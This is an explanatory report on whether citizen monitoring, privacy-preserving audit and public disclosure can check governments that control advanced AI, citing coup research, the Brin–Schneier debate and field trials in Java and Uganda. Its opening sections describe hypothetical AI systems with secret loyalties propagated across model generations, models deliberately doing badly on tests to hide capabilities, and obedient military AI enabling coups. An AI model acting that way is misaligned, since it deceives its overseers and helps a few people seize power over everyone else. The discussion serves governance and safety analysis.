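# Citizen monitoring, privacy-preserving audit and public disclosure as checks on states that control advanced AI

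## What are these checks, and what abuse are they meant to prevent?

Citizen monitoring, privacy-preserving audit and public disclosure are three proposed ways of holding a government to account once it controls advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at work that matters for holding power, such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations, planning and persuasion. A government controls such systems if it owns them, commands them or has privileged access to them. The concern is that these systems could do the work of the soldiers, officials and police that every government has so far depended on.

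That dependence has restrained rulers because the people who carry out orders can refuse them, delay them or tell a journalist. A president who wants to jail his opponents needs investigators to build the cases, prosecutors to bring them and guards to hold the prisoners. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably averted something worse. The protection was always partial, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, by the 2025 report's count, and each found enough people willing to carry it out.

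### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

One is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, whereas developers can train an AI system to be obedient. The three expect strong pressure to make government systems obey both the law and their superiors, but they doubt that it will always succeed. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which provides a respectable reason to demand obedience from military systems. Laws, orders and ethical norms also conflict, and it is hard to specify in advance how a system should handle those conflicts. In one of their scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. In a war or an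 emergency, a government might deploy such robots before anyone had settled that question.

Another abuse is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system is trained to secretly serve one person or group. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to build a secret allegiance into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, and so on until the army acquired a system that carried it. Testing systems when the military buys them might be too late, because they would already be trying to pass the tests. In April 2025 Forethought judged that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work. Automating AI research would remove many of the human witnesses to that work. Whether auditors could still find the loyalty would depend on how much of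 the model and its training data they could inspect, and on whether their own AI tools were as good as the developer's.

Exclusive access to capabilities is another risk. If only a handful of executives or officials could use the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they could abuse power even if neither the army nor the civil service had adopted AI. They might also conceal these capabilities. For example, a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

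This argument rests on incentives and invented scenarios, and should be weighed accordingly. According to the paper, all three factors require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most where governments and armies have deployed AI widely.

### Sudden seizure and slow abuse

A coup is the extreme case of abuse. It may take only a night and a few people. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI: a command structure that gives one person control, a hidden loyalty in the AI, the hacking of systems already in service, and the secret construction of a new force.

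Abuse can also happen slowly, through powers the government already holds, while elections and courts continue. Governments often have more legal power than they have staff to use, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. A leader could then have every citizen's messages read and every tax return checked, but bring cases only against opponents. Each case might be sound in itself. The abuse would lie in the choice of targets, which nobody could detect by examining a single case.

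In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues argue that the harm from state surveillance tends to stay hidden until a whistleblower or a lawsuit exposes it. They describe China's Sharp Eyes programme, which links more than 200 million cameras, and a platform in Xinjiang that combines camera, Wi-Fi and checkpoint data to flag "risky" people. Their examples from democracies are more relevant to oversight. They report that legislators discovered some programmes, including the American "Quiet Skies" system for scoring air travellers, only after leaks, and that courts reviewed live facial recognition at protests months after police had used it. Because they chose these cases to support their argument, the cases cannot show how often ordinary oversight catches an abuse early.

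The difference between slow abuse and a coup matters because monitoring, audit and disclosure all take time. Slow abuse may leave months or years to use them, but they can help against a coup mainly beforehand, by exposing preparations such as an unexplained order for drones or a training run that nobody authorised. Forethought's policy post similarly predicts that tools for helping citizens inform themselves and organise would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but might help a great deal against a gradual erosion of checks.

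### How governments use frontier AI in late 2026

The best-documented case is the United States. In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements to put the products of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on its secret and top-secret networks. Troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* noted that officials gave little detail about how they would use the new tools. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, had reached 1.3 million staff after five months. The September figure was more than 2 million users in one week, according to a senior official cited in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

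Anthropic tried to limit these uses by contract, seeking terms that would restrict the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The US Department of Defense insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and began moving its classified work to other suppliers. About 90 per cent of that work had moved by September, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), while the two sides fought over the designation in court. By then, US forces had used Claude in the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

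Intelligence agencies disclose less. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts search very large stores of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The director of the CIA has said that his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Forethought's policy post describes an executive order that gives some parts of the US government privileged access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, which is a mild and official form of exclusive access. Evidence about other states is thinner. US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used an AI tool called ARTEX to break into systems connected to several federal agencies,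 but China denies this and investigators have not settled the matter (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*).

Police forces use AI for more routine work, and their mistakes are easier to see. In New Jersey, officers use it to draft incident reports, and AI-equipped cameras follow pedestrians and drivers through the state capital, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). A national policing body has told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* cites, among other reasons for concern, a case in which West Midlands Police relied on a chatbot's account of disorder at a football match that had never taken place. The force was preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting supporters. London's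 Metropolitan Police has written extensive rules for its own use of AI. But the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad found in a review, covered by LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, that the force can rewrite those rules at will and that the bodies that scrutinise it can rarely compel it to do anything.

These reports show AI shortening the work of the people who could refuse, but none shows it replacing them. Some of the time savings are large. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an AI agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the officer whose team built it. Elsewhere the gains are modest. An official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, on a commercial model, what took him four hours on government systems. So rulers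 still depend on people, but they will soon need fewer of them for some tasks.

### The three checks

**Sousveillance** is the recording and monitoring of those in authority by the people subject to them. A resident who films the police officers at her front door is practising it. Steve Mann, a Canadian pioneer of wearable computers, coined the word from the French *sous*, "below", and *veiller*, "to watch", in contrast to "surveillance", watching from above. The blog post *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance* dates the term to 1998, and the Ottawa Citizen (2002) reported on a "World Sousveillance Day" on which participants would photograph the security cameras in shopping centres. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003), the standard academic reference, describes five public performances staged in 2001 in the streets, shops and restaurants of a Canadian city to explore how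 people responded to wearable recording devices.

In their best-known example, which needed no such equipment, Los Angeles resident George Holliday videotaped police officers beating Rodney King after a traffic stop. The footage led to a trial that ended without a conviction, though a federal jury later convicted two of the officers. The writer David Brin and the security technologist Bruce Schneier have long disagreed about whether a population with cameras can restrain its officials at all.

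A **privacy-preserving audit** shows whether someone followed the rules without revealing the underlying data to the auditor or the public. Similarly, a weighbridge lets an inspector check whether a sealed lorry's load exceeds the legal limit without seeing what is inside. An audit of a spy agency could show a court that analysts had searched only the accounts a judge had approved, without revealing whose accounts they were. An audit of a government's AI systems could work the same way, provided the systems kept logs.

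**Public disclosure** makes information available to everyone, as when a restaurant posts its hygiene score in the window. For a state that controls advanced AI, the information would concern AI research, the capabilities of its systems and any wrongdoing by officials. It might come out voluntarily, under a legal duty, or through a leak or lawsuit. For example, records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public in September 2026 because the news site The Intercept sued for them (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

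### From record to sanction

A camera, an audit or a published document does not restrain anyone by itself. Five things have to happen, in this order:

1. The act leaves a record.
2. Someone independent of the official obtains the record.
3. Someone establishes that it is true.
4. An audience able to act learns of it.
5. A sanction follows, meaning any cost to the official: prosecution, dismissal, electoral defeat, loss of funds, or the refusal of others to cooperate.

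In an invented case, a provincial governor tells the tax office's AI system to investigate her rival's donors. In a month it opens 400 cases, 360 of them against those donors, and every case cites a real error in a tax return. The system's log contains her instruction. An inspector with a legal right to the log takes a copy, compares it with another held outside the tax office, and finds that nobody has altered the log. The inspector reports to the provincial assembly, which removes the governor, and a court throws out the cases.

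Suppose the system keeps no log. Four hundred people each receive a letter about a genuine error, and nobody sees a pattern unless they find one another and compare donations. If there is a log but the tax office decides who may read it, the inspector never learns of the instruction. If she gets the log but no outside copy exists, the governor calls it a forgery, and she cannot prove it is genuine. If she can verify the log but has to file her findings as secret, the assembly members who could act on them never learn of them. And if she publishes her findings in a province where the governor appoints the judges and the governor's party controls the assembly, the cases go ahead even though everybody knows what she found.

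If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all five steps would succeed together about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Independence is a generous assumption, because an official who wants to escape sanction can choose which step to attack. A governor with obedient judges, for example, has no need to tamper with logs. Strengthening a strong step therefore achieves little while another stays weak, and each of the three checks is strong at only some steps. Citizens with cameras create records that officials do not hold, audits obtain and verify official records, and disclosure makes the findings public. The sanction still has to come from a court, a legislature, an employer or the voters.

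A tax clerk who refused the governor's instruction would have stopped the letters before any went out, without an inspector or a judge. The five steps mostly take effect after the harm is done, and they deter the governor only if she expects every one of them to succeed.

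## Does being watched by citizens restrain officials?

Citizens with cameras can record what officials do but can seldom punish them, and writers have argued since the 1990s about whether such watching restrains anyone. Economists and political scientists have tested this in randomised trials, several of them on village officials and clinic staff. In those trials, officials changed their conduct mainly when they expected someone with power over them to see the evidence. Watching by people without that power usually changed little, except where the watchers were protecting their own money.

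### The dispute between Brin and Schneier

David Brin, a novelist who trained as a physicist, made the case for citizen monitoring in his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society*. He argues that power stays in check when everyone, including the powerful, has to act where others can observe and criticise them, which he calls **reciprocal accountability**. He says science, markets, courts and democracy already work this way, since each relies on participants who know enough to catch one another's errors.

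Brin would treat surveillance the same way. In *On Surveillance and Privacy* (2010), he writes that he has spent a decade challenging privacy advocates to name any period in which restrictions kept information from elites for long, and that nobody has offered a major example. If the powerful will always find a way to look, a law against looking only drives them to do it in secret, and the remaining question is whether everyone else can look back. He admits that a society in which everyone can see everything might go wrong, but thinks one in which only the elite can see is certain to.

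The argument depends heavily on the historical claim, and an unanswered challenge is weak support for it. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, also argues that encryption can blind elites without their consent. The computing power needed to crack a well-encrypted message grows exponentially with the length of the key, but the computing power needed to encrypt it does not, so users can stay ahead of a government with much larger computers. He concedes that quantum computing might change this, and that a spy can watch people as they type. Encryption also doesn't protect people from street cameras, and McCluskey concludes that nobody should regard what they do in a public place as private.

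Bruce Schneier (2008) objects in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that when two parties disclose the same information, the more powerful one gains more from it. His example is a police officer who stops you and demands identification. Once the officer has your name, he can search police databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for his identification in return, but you have no database to search and no watch list to put him on.

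Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines what new information is worth to them. Suppose, for illustration, that information has the value *Iᵖ*, where *I* is the amount someone holds and *p* is their power. An officer with *p* = 3 and a citizen with *p* = 1 each hold two units about the other, so the officer's information is worth 2³ = 8 and the citizen's is worth 2. If each then discloses one more unit, the officer's information is worth 3³ = 27 and the citizen's is worth 3. An equal exchange has widened the gap between them from 6 to 24. The example illustrates the objection that mutual disclosure preserves a balance of power only between parties who were equal to begin with. Nobody has measured such exponents.

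Advanced AI would probably raise the exponent on the government's side, because a police force that can have a machine read every record it holds gets more out of each one. Citizens can use AI too, but no software gives them the authority to detain anyone.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that disparities of power are an old problem and that secrecy makes them worse, because if the strong gain most from information, they also gain most from secrets. He argues that free societies have coped by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against business magnates and unions against management, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. A thousand people with little individual power can hire a lawyer together. He also asks who would decide who is powerful enough to be watched, since the powerful would presumably make that decision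 and exempt themselves.

He cites the arrests of people who record the police as evidence that citizens can restrain officials by watching them back. He writes that these arrests happen almost monthly and that judges throw them out every time. He gives no count and names no cases, and "every time" is hard to believe. Even if it were true, it would show only that citizens can prevail with the help of independent judges, and he needs a broader claim than that.

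Schneier and Brin disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Schneier wants cameras pointed at police officers and installed in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he supports laws that open government records and meetings to the public. He writes that forced openness in government narrows its power advantage over the public and is generally good. Brin noted with some satisfaction that this amounts to sousveillance.

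Schneier and Brin disagree about how to protect citizens' privacy. Schneier thinks that forcing ordinary people to be open widens the power gap between them and the government, and he opposes surveillance programmes that sweep in everyone without probable cause or a warrant. Brin also calls privacy a human need, but he does not believe that rules against official snooping hold, and he wants people to rely on being able to catch the snoop. He compares this to a restaurant with open tables, where diners could eavesdrop on one another but seldom do because their neighbours would notice. Paper screens between the tables would feel more private but would let an eavesdropper listen undetected. The analogy is much less convincing for a government agency that reads messages in a building nobody else may enter, because diners are roughly equal and can all see one another.

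So the disagreement is largely about a factual question, whether law can stop a government from looking. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics agrees with Brin that it cannot, arguing that privacy laws failed to stop the National Security Agency. The post proposes instead to record who uses personal data and for what, so that people can detect misuse and sue. It also proposes demanding that governments enforce every law consistently, and repealing any law that society could not bear to see enforced that way. This bears on selective prosecution, because a governor who sends her tax inspectors after a rival's donors relies on small offences that nearly everyone commits.

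Exposure may not hurt the person exposed, though both sides assume it does. McCluskey observes that large parts of the population openly supported slavery, apartheid and many wars, so revealing them would have changed little. Influence-buying can survive publicity too. When politicians reward campaign donors with import quotas on sugar, each consumer loses too little to change their vote, while the producers gain enough to change theirs. Brin has since conceded part of this. According to the Foresight Institute's seminar summary, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, he thinks a society able to watch its elites would still face the danger of a majority openly voting to suppress a minority. His remedy is a culture that despises nosiness more than nonconformity, but this depends on social norms, which are hard to design an institution around.

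### The Crespo recording

Schneier gives a good example of what a citizen's recording can do. In 2005 police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in a New York City lift. A surveillance camera had filmed the shooting, so the dispute was about his interrogation, not his guilt. Crespo claimed that Detective Christopher Perino had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer and had told him that he must sign a confession before he could see a judge. Perino denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo at all.

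Crespo had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. His lawyers put a transcript and a CD into evidence. Shortly afterwards, the prosecution lowered its plea offer from 15 years to seven, and he took it. Perino was indicted separately for perjury.

Without the recording, it would have been a murder suspect's word against a detective's, and few people would have believed the suspect. But Crespo also needed, and had, a lawyer who could introduce the recording, a court that would admit it, and a perjury law under which the detective could be punished for his denial. If the court had taken instructions from the police, Crespo would probably have received the longer sentence despite having proof.

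The recording exposed Perino afterwards but did not restrain him during the interrogation, because he did not know about it. To change their conduct in advance, officials have to expect that someone may be recording and that the recording will have consequences for them. A single case cannot show how often they expect this. Schneier concludes that police should record all interrogations and that defendants should have a right to the recordings. That would make the expectation general, rather than dependent on a suspect happening to have a recorder.

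### Road-building in Java

Officials who steal do not report it, so most research on corruption has relied on what people believe about it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured it directly. In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical grant for such work was about $8,800, more than the village's usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at three public meetings.

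Olken compared two kinds of monitoring. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, residents and officials learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency was certain to inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. The auditors would also read out their findings at an open village meeting.

Separately, Olken tried to strengthen monitoring by the villagers. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head, who normally issued the invitations, could fill the room with supporters. The project therefore distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each accounting meeting in about two-thirds of the villages. In half of those villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. Villagers returned the forms to a sealed box, and a research staff member read a summary aloud at the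 meeting.

After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten core samples in each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted any spending the village reported above that estimate as missing money. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, so he also built four short test roads to measure these losses.

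The threat of an audit cut missing spending on the roads from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points, a drop of about 30 per cent. In one version of the analysis, the effect for the roads alone is only about five points and is not statistically significant. When the measure includes culverts and other small works, the effect is about nine points in every version. The main round of audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that had received an early audit did no better than those that had only heard the warning. The theft therefore apparently fell because people expected an audit.

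The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40 per cent, and made discussion of corruption more likely. But overall missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Even with the comment forms, meetings very rarely led to serious action such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

This average combines different results for wages and materials. Invitations reduced missing wage payments by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. Villagers do not seem to have known more about the missing wages than about the materials. In a household survey, their suspicions tracked overcharging for materials but were almost unrelated to missing wages. Olken tentatively suggests that invitations reduced wage theft because villagers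 had more to gain from challenging it. Officials commonly stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their labour, and a worker who discovered this might hope to be paid. A thin layer of gravel harms everybody slightly, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. When schools distributed them, missing spending fell by between five and nine percentage points, though not all of the estimates are statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, missing spending did not change, and the returned forms were more favourable to the project, presumably because the heads had given them to friends.

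Close to a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors reported some fault in 90 per cent of villages, but most findings were procedural, such as a missing receipt, and could not have supported a prosecution. Officials mainly had to fear embarrassment and defeat at the polls. Olken's point estimates suggest that an audit cut missing spending to about 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years.

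Officials also appear to have shifted some of their gains into jobs for relatives. The auditors examined accounts and construction but not hiring, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, against an average of 30 per cent for all households. An honest manager might also hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard. Olken thinks favouritism is the likelier explanation but that the evidence does not prove it.

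The comparison is limited because these villages already held public accounting meetings, so the experiment measures the effect of adding participation to a system that had some. It also covered only one round of construction, and auditors who returned every year might come to know the officials well enough to take bribes from them.

### Clinics in Uganda

A health programme in Uganda produced the most encouraging evidence for monitoring by citizens. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied a project in which local organisations ran two rounds of village meetings about the nearest government clinic and helped residents hold its staff to account. A year later, the communities were monitoring their clinics more closely, and the staff appeared to be working harder. Absenteeism fell, more people used the clinics, and child mortality declined. The trial covered 50 clinics,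 and a follow-up found that the gains persisted four years after the programme, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the changes in staff behaviour and clinic use, but qualified some other findings.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports on a much larger trial modelled on the first. The programme began in 2014. The main analysis covers 187 clinics in 16 districts and 7,288 households, which interviewers visited before and after the programme.

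Each community in the programme received a report card that compared its clinic with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical meeting to discuss the card and draw up a plan, and the clinic's staff met separately to draw up their own. Representatives of both groups then agreed a "social contract" that listed what each would do, and organisers returned every six months to check progress.

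Twenty months later, Raffler and colleagues found no increase in citizen monitoring, the pressure staff felt or clinic use, and no improvement in health. Most of the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. The estimate for pressure on staff was less precise, but slightly negative.

The quality of care did improve, but only by 0.07 of a standard deviation; researchers conventionally call 0.2 a weak effect. Patients' satisfaction rose by a similar amount. The most important component was the supply of medicines. Treated clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. Clinic staff in Uganda often stole drugs to sell privately, so less theft, more careful ordering or both could explain the change. Staff apparently responded to the report cards and meetings themselves, since the improvement did not come through pressure from patients.

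Raffler and colleagues offer several reasons why citizens did not press harder. Fewer than one in five households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings, although 100 active people might have been enough. Residents could not tell whether bad results came from lazy staff or from the government failing to send medicines, and staff could always blame the government. Above all, patients could not punish anyone. District and subcounty health officials did have authority over the staff, and where they had attended the meetings, the effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because officials' attendance was not randomized and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, but it agrees with what Olken found in Java.

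People might also have kept quiet for fear of being taken for government opponents, since Uganda is a semi-authoritarian state. But the programme's effect on monitoring did not differ between areas where the ruling party was strong and areas where it was weak, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Why did the first Ugandan trial succeed? Raffler and colleagues point to the state of public health beforehand. Their comparison of similar programmes in six settings gives the following picture:

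| Setting | Programme began | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births, at the start | More citizen pressure | More use of clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2015 | 28 | No | No |
| Tanzania | 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, later trial | 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, first trial | 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

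Clinic use rose only in the three settings with the most child deaths, and citizen pressure rose only in the first Ugandan trial. On this reading, such programmes help mainly by bringing sick people to a clinic when few would otherwise have gone, and have little to do with holding anyone to account. Six settings are too few to establish this, and the first trial was much smaller than the later one, so chance may explain part of the difference between their results. Still, anyone who cites the 2009 result as proof that watching restrains officials is relying on the only one of these trials in which citizens are known to have become more demanding.

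### Police cameras in Washington

A randomised trial in Washington, DC, tested the effect of observation by itself. When the city's Metropolitan Police Department introduced body cameras, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock ran the trial with 2,224 officers, roughly half of whom received cameras. In the results, published in 2019, officers with cameras used force and drew civilian complaints at about the same rate as officers without them, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

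The most obvious explanation is that officers do not mind being recorded, but there are others. Officers with and without cameras could attend the same incident, so the cameras may have influenced both groups and narrowed the difference between them. Any bystander with a phone might also have been filming, so a body camera may have added little to officers' existing expectation of being recorded.

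The cameras also belonged to the police. Officers wore and operated them, and the department kept the footage. The trial therefore tests whether an additional record changes conduct when the police hold it, but not when a resident does, as Crespo did. Schneier had noticed the same problem with cameras in squad cars, which police use for their own protection and which stop recording at about the point where a suspect might need them.

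### When watching changed conduct

Monitoring worked mostly where it came with a power to punish. Village officials in Java feared auditors whose findings would reach the voters. Ugandan clinic staff apparently took more notice when their superiors were present. Patients with report cards could make no comparable threat, and police superiors could still ignore what body cameras recorded. The punishment did not have to be severe. Prosecutions were rare in Java, but the prospect of shame and a lost election seems to have been enough to reduce theft by nearly a third.

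The Javanese audits combined control from above with scrutiny by villagers. Government auditors checked the accounts and inspected the construction, which villagers could not easily do themselves. The findings then went to an open meeting, and villagers, unlike the auditors, could vote. Every audited village had both elements, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The effect was stronger before elections, which suggests that the local audience mattered.

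A personal stake could partly make up for a lack of formal power, as it did for the workers who recovered their wages. Independence also mattered, since the same comment form worked when it came from a school but failed when it came from a neighbourhood head. This suggests that any scheme may fail if officials choose who may complain.

These trials studied theft and neglect by junior officials in countries where someone higher up was willing to have them checked. None tested citizen monitoring of a national leadership. National leaders who send auditors to a village don't put their own careers at risk. When the abuse begins in the president's office, the audit agency works for the person it should be investigating, so audits, the method that performed best in Java, may not be available. Citizens also take larger risks when they film soldiers than when they complain about road materials, and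 retaliation or doubts about fake video can now keep a recording from being decisive.

### Officials who act through AI

Filming can expose abuses that happen in front of people. George Holliday could film the beating of Rodney King because it took place on a street. But a passer-by can't film an official telling an AI system to search union members' messages or rank taxpayers for investigation. The person affected sees only the outcome, such as a letter, a refused permit or an unexplained search at the airport. Even when Javanese villagers could walk on the road they suspected, engineers had to take core samples to measure what was missing.

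Citizens would also find it even harder to assign blame than Ugandan patients did. A clinic nurse could blame the government for not delivering medicines, but an official whose system has wrongly flagged someone can blame the model, the company that built it, the data or the colleague who set the threshold. Several of these excuses may be partly true. Without access to the system, a citizen cannot tell a malicious instruction from an ordinary error, and so does not know whom to press or what to demand.

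Olken's finding about wages suggests that citizens would still pursue abuses that harm them personally. Someone who loses a pension because of an automated decision has a strong reason to find out why. Mass surveillance is more like a road built with too little gravel. It harms each person a little, most people never notice it, and those who do can hope that somebody else will object. Citizen monitoring is therefore likely to catch wrongful decisions about individuals more often than it catches programmes that collect everybody's data, although those programmes may matter more for holding power.

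People can infer some of what they cannot see by comparing results. In the invented case of the governor and her rival's donors, a campaigning organisation that collected the tax letters could find the pattern without seeing her instruction. Brin had this kind of pooling in mind. The comment forms in Java offer modest support for it. They did not make corruption a more frequent topic at meetings, but made serious action somewhat more likely. Olken suspects that villagers were readier to side with a critic once they knew that many neighbours agreed. But a statistical pattern is weaker evidence than a recording. The tax office can reply that those donors really made more mistakes, and outsiders would need to know about the taxpayers who received no letter to refute this.

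Some AI systems will act in public, as police drones and the cameras that follow pedestrians already do, and people can film them. A police officer who sees a phone pointed at him may hold back because he fears for his job or reputation, but a drone has no job or reputation to lose. Filming a drone can restrain only the person who sent it, and only if someone can identify that person and hold him accountable. As governments replace officers with machines, fewer of the people carrying out an order will be where citizens can film them.

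Experience with audits in Java suggests that officials may move towards whatever nobody is checking. Police officers who expect residents to film every arrest could come to prefer methods that leave nothing to film, such as an automated watch list. A resident can film the officer who comes to her door, but the police hold the log of the query that led him there, and she will need a court or an inspector to get it.

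## How do retaliation, surveillance and fake video weaken citizen monitoring?

Since June 2025, residents of several American cities have filmed federal immigration agents at work. Their recordings have discredited official accounts of an arrest and of a fatal shooting. Agents have also photographed, identified and sometimes arrested the people filming them, and some observers have stopped monitoring. The resulting lawsuits document in unusual detail what happens to citizens who monitor a government that can also monitor them.

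### Video against official accounts

The agents work for the Department of Homeland Security, many of them in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They began large operations in Los Angeles in June 2025 and in Minneapolis and St Paul that December. Thousands of people in the Minneapolis area have gone out to observe the agents, according to Fortune (2026). Some walked to raids and filmed them on their phones, and others followed the agents' cars.

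Six observers and protesters sued. In *Order* (2026), Judge Katherine Menendez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota compared both sides' accounts with the available video. A senior ICE official had stated that one of the six, Abdikadir Noor, shouted obscenities and threw rocks and ice at officers. The videos, some of which the official had cited himself, show other people throwing snow. Noor has a phone in one hand and is holding out his arms to keep protesters away from an officer, pushing some of them back. Menendez provisionally concluded that the videos largely contradicted the official and that the officers had no grounds to arrest Noor.

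Footage was less help to Susan Tincher, whom agents pulled to the ground within about 15 seconds of telling her to get back. Officials said she had tried to push past an officer, but she and two witnesses contradicted this. No recording covered the disputed seconds, because one of the witnesses began filming only when Tincher was already on the ground and the government could find no video of its own. Menendez believed Tincher, largely because her side had given sworn statements while the government relied on unsworn reports.

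In January 2026, federal agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis, Renee Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th, according to Bloomberg Government's *Limits on ICE Agents in Minnesota Blocked by Appeals Court* (2026). Pretti was an observer, but Trump administration officials said he had committed domestic terrorism and called him a "would-be assassin". Bystanders' videos refuted these claims, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). Michael Khalili, who had spent months observing agents in the city, believes the official story was disproved only because people had filmed the shooting.

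It is harder to say what sanctions, if any, the videos led to. The Los Angeles judge Hernán Vera noted in *Order Granting Revised Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the homeland security secretary and the acting head of ICE had left their posts by July. Officials leave for many reasons, so the departures do not show that anyone lost a job because of the footage.

### A right that is hard to enforce

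Eight days before Pretti's death, Menendez had ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers people who peacefully observe and record officers in public. She cited seven regional appeals courts that had reached similar conclusions. The appeals court above her had left the question open in 2023, holding only that the law did not clearly establish a right to observe the police as of 2015. Menendez did not extend the protection to following agents' cars, but she held that following them safely does not by itself entitle agents to stop the driver. Fifteen of the 34 sworn statements before her described such stops.

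The appeals court suspended her order two days after Pretti died. Its judges had watched the same videos and, in a passage Bloomberg Government quotes, described the conduct as "some of it peaceful but much of it not". JURIST's *US appeals court declines to block federal officer tactics at Minnesota protests* reports that they found the order too broad and too vague for such varied protests, and thought the government had made a strong showing that it would win the appeal. The two courts were partly answering different questions, since Menendez had examined what happened to particular people and the appeals judges asked whether one order could govern every encounter. Even if Noor's footage cleared him of throwing rocks, it could not settle how officers should treat a crowd in which other people had thrown things.

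In Los Angeles, Vera first restricted the agents' use of force in September 2025. In April 2026, the regional appeals court agreed that the journalists and observers who had sued deserved protection, but it sent the order back because parts of it also covered people who had not sued. The Supreme Court has disapproved of such broad orders in recent years, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit says injunction against DHS targeting journalists at protests*.

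Vera's narrower version, issued in July, protects seven named people and the members of two journalists' organisations in seven counties. Agents may not disperse these people from a street to stop them recording, unless the people are obstructing operations, vandalising property or standing in a dangerous crowd. A passer-by filming from the same pavement has the same constitutional right but cannot enforce this order. While the case went through the courts, witnesses described further violence, including a March 2026 incident in which a man lost an eye to a projectile.

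### The danger to agents

*ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that homeland security officials have called recording agents and posting the videos "doxxing", the publication of details that expose someone to harm. They have some reason to worry. The Minneapolis videos show people pelting outnumbered officers with snow, and the ICE official told the court that officers had been hurt. Officials also said a gunman opened fire on an immigration facility in September 2025, according to Value the Markets' *Apple takes down app*. Agents whose faces and names circulate online may reasonably fear for their families.

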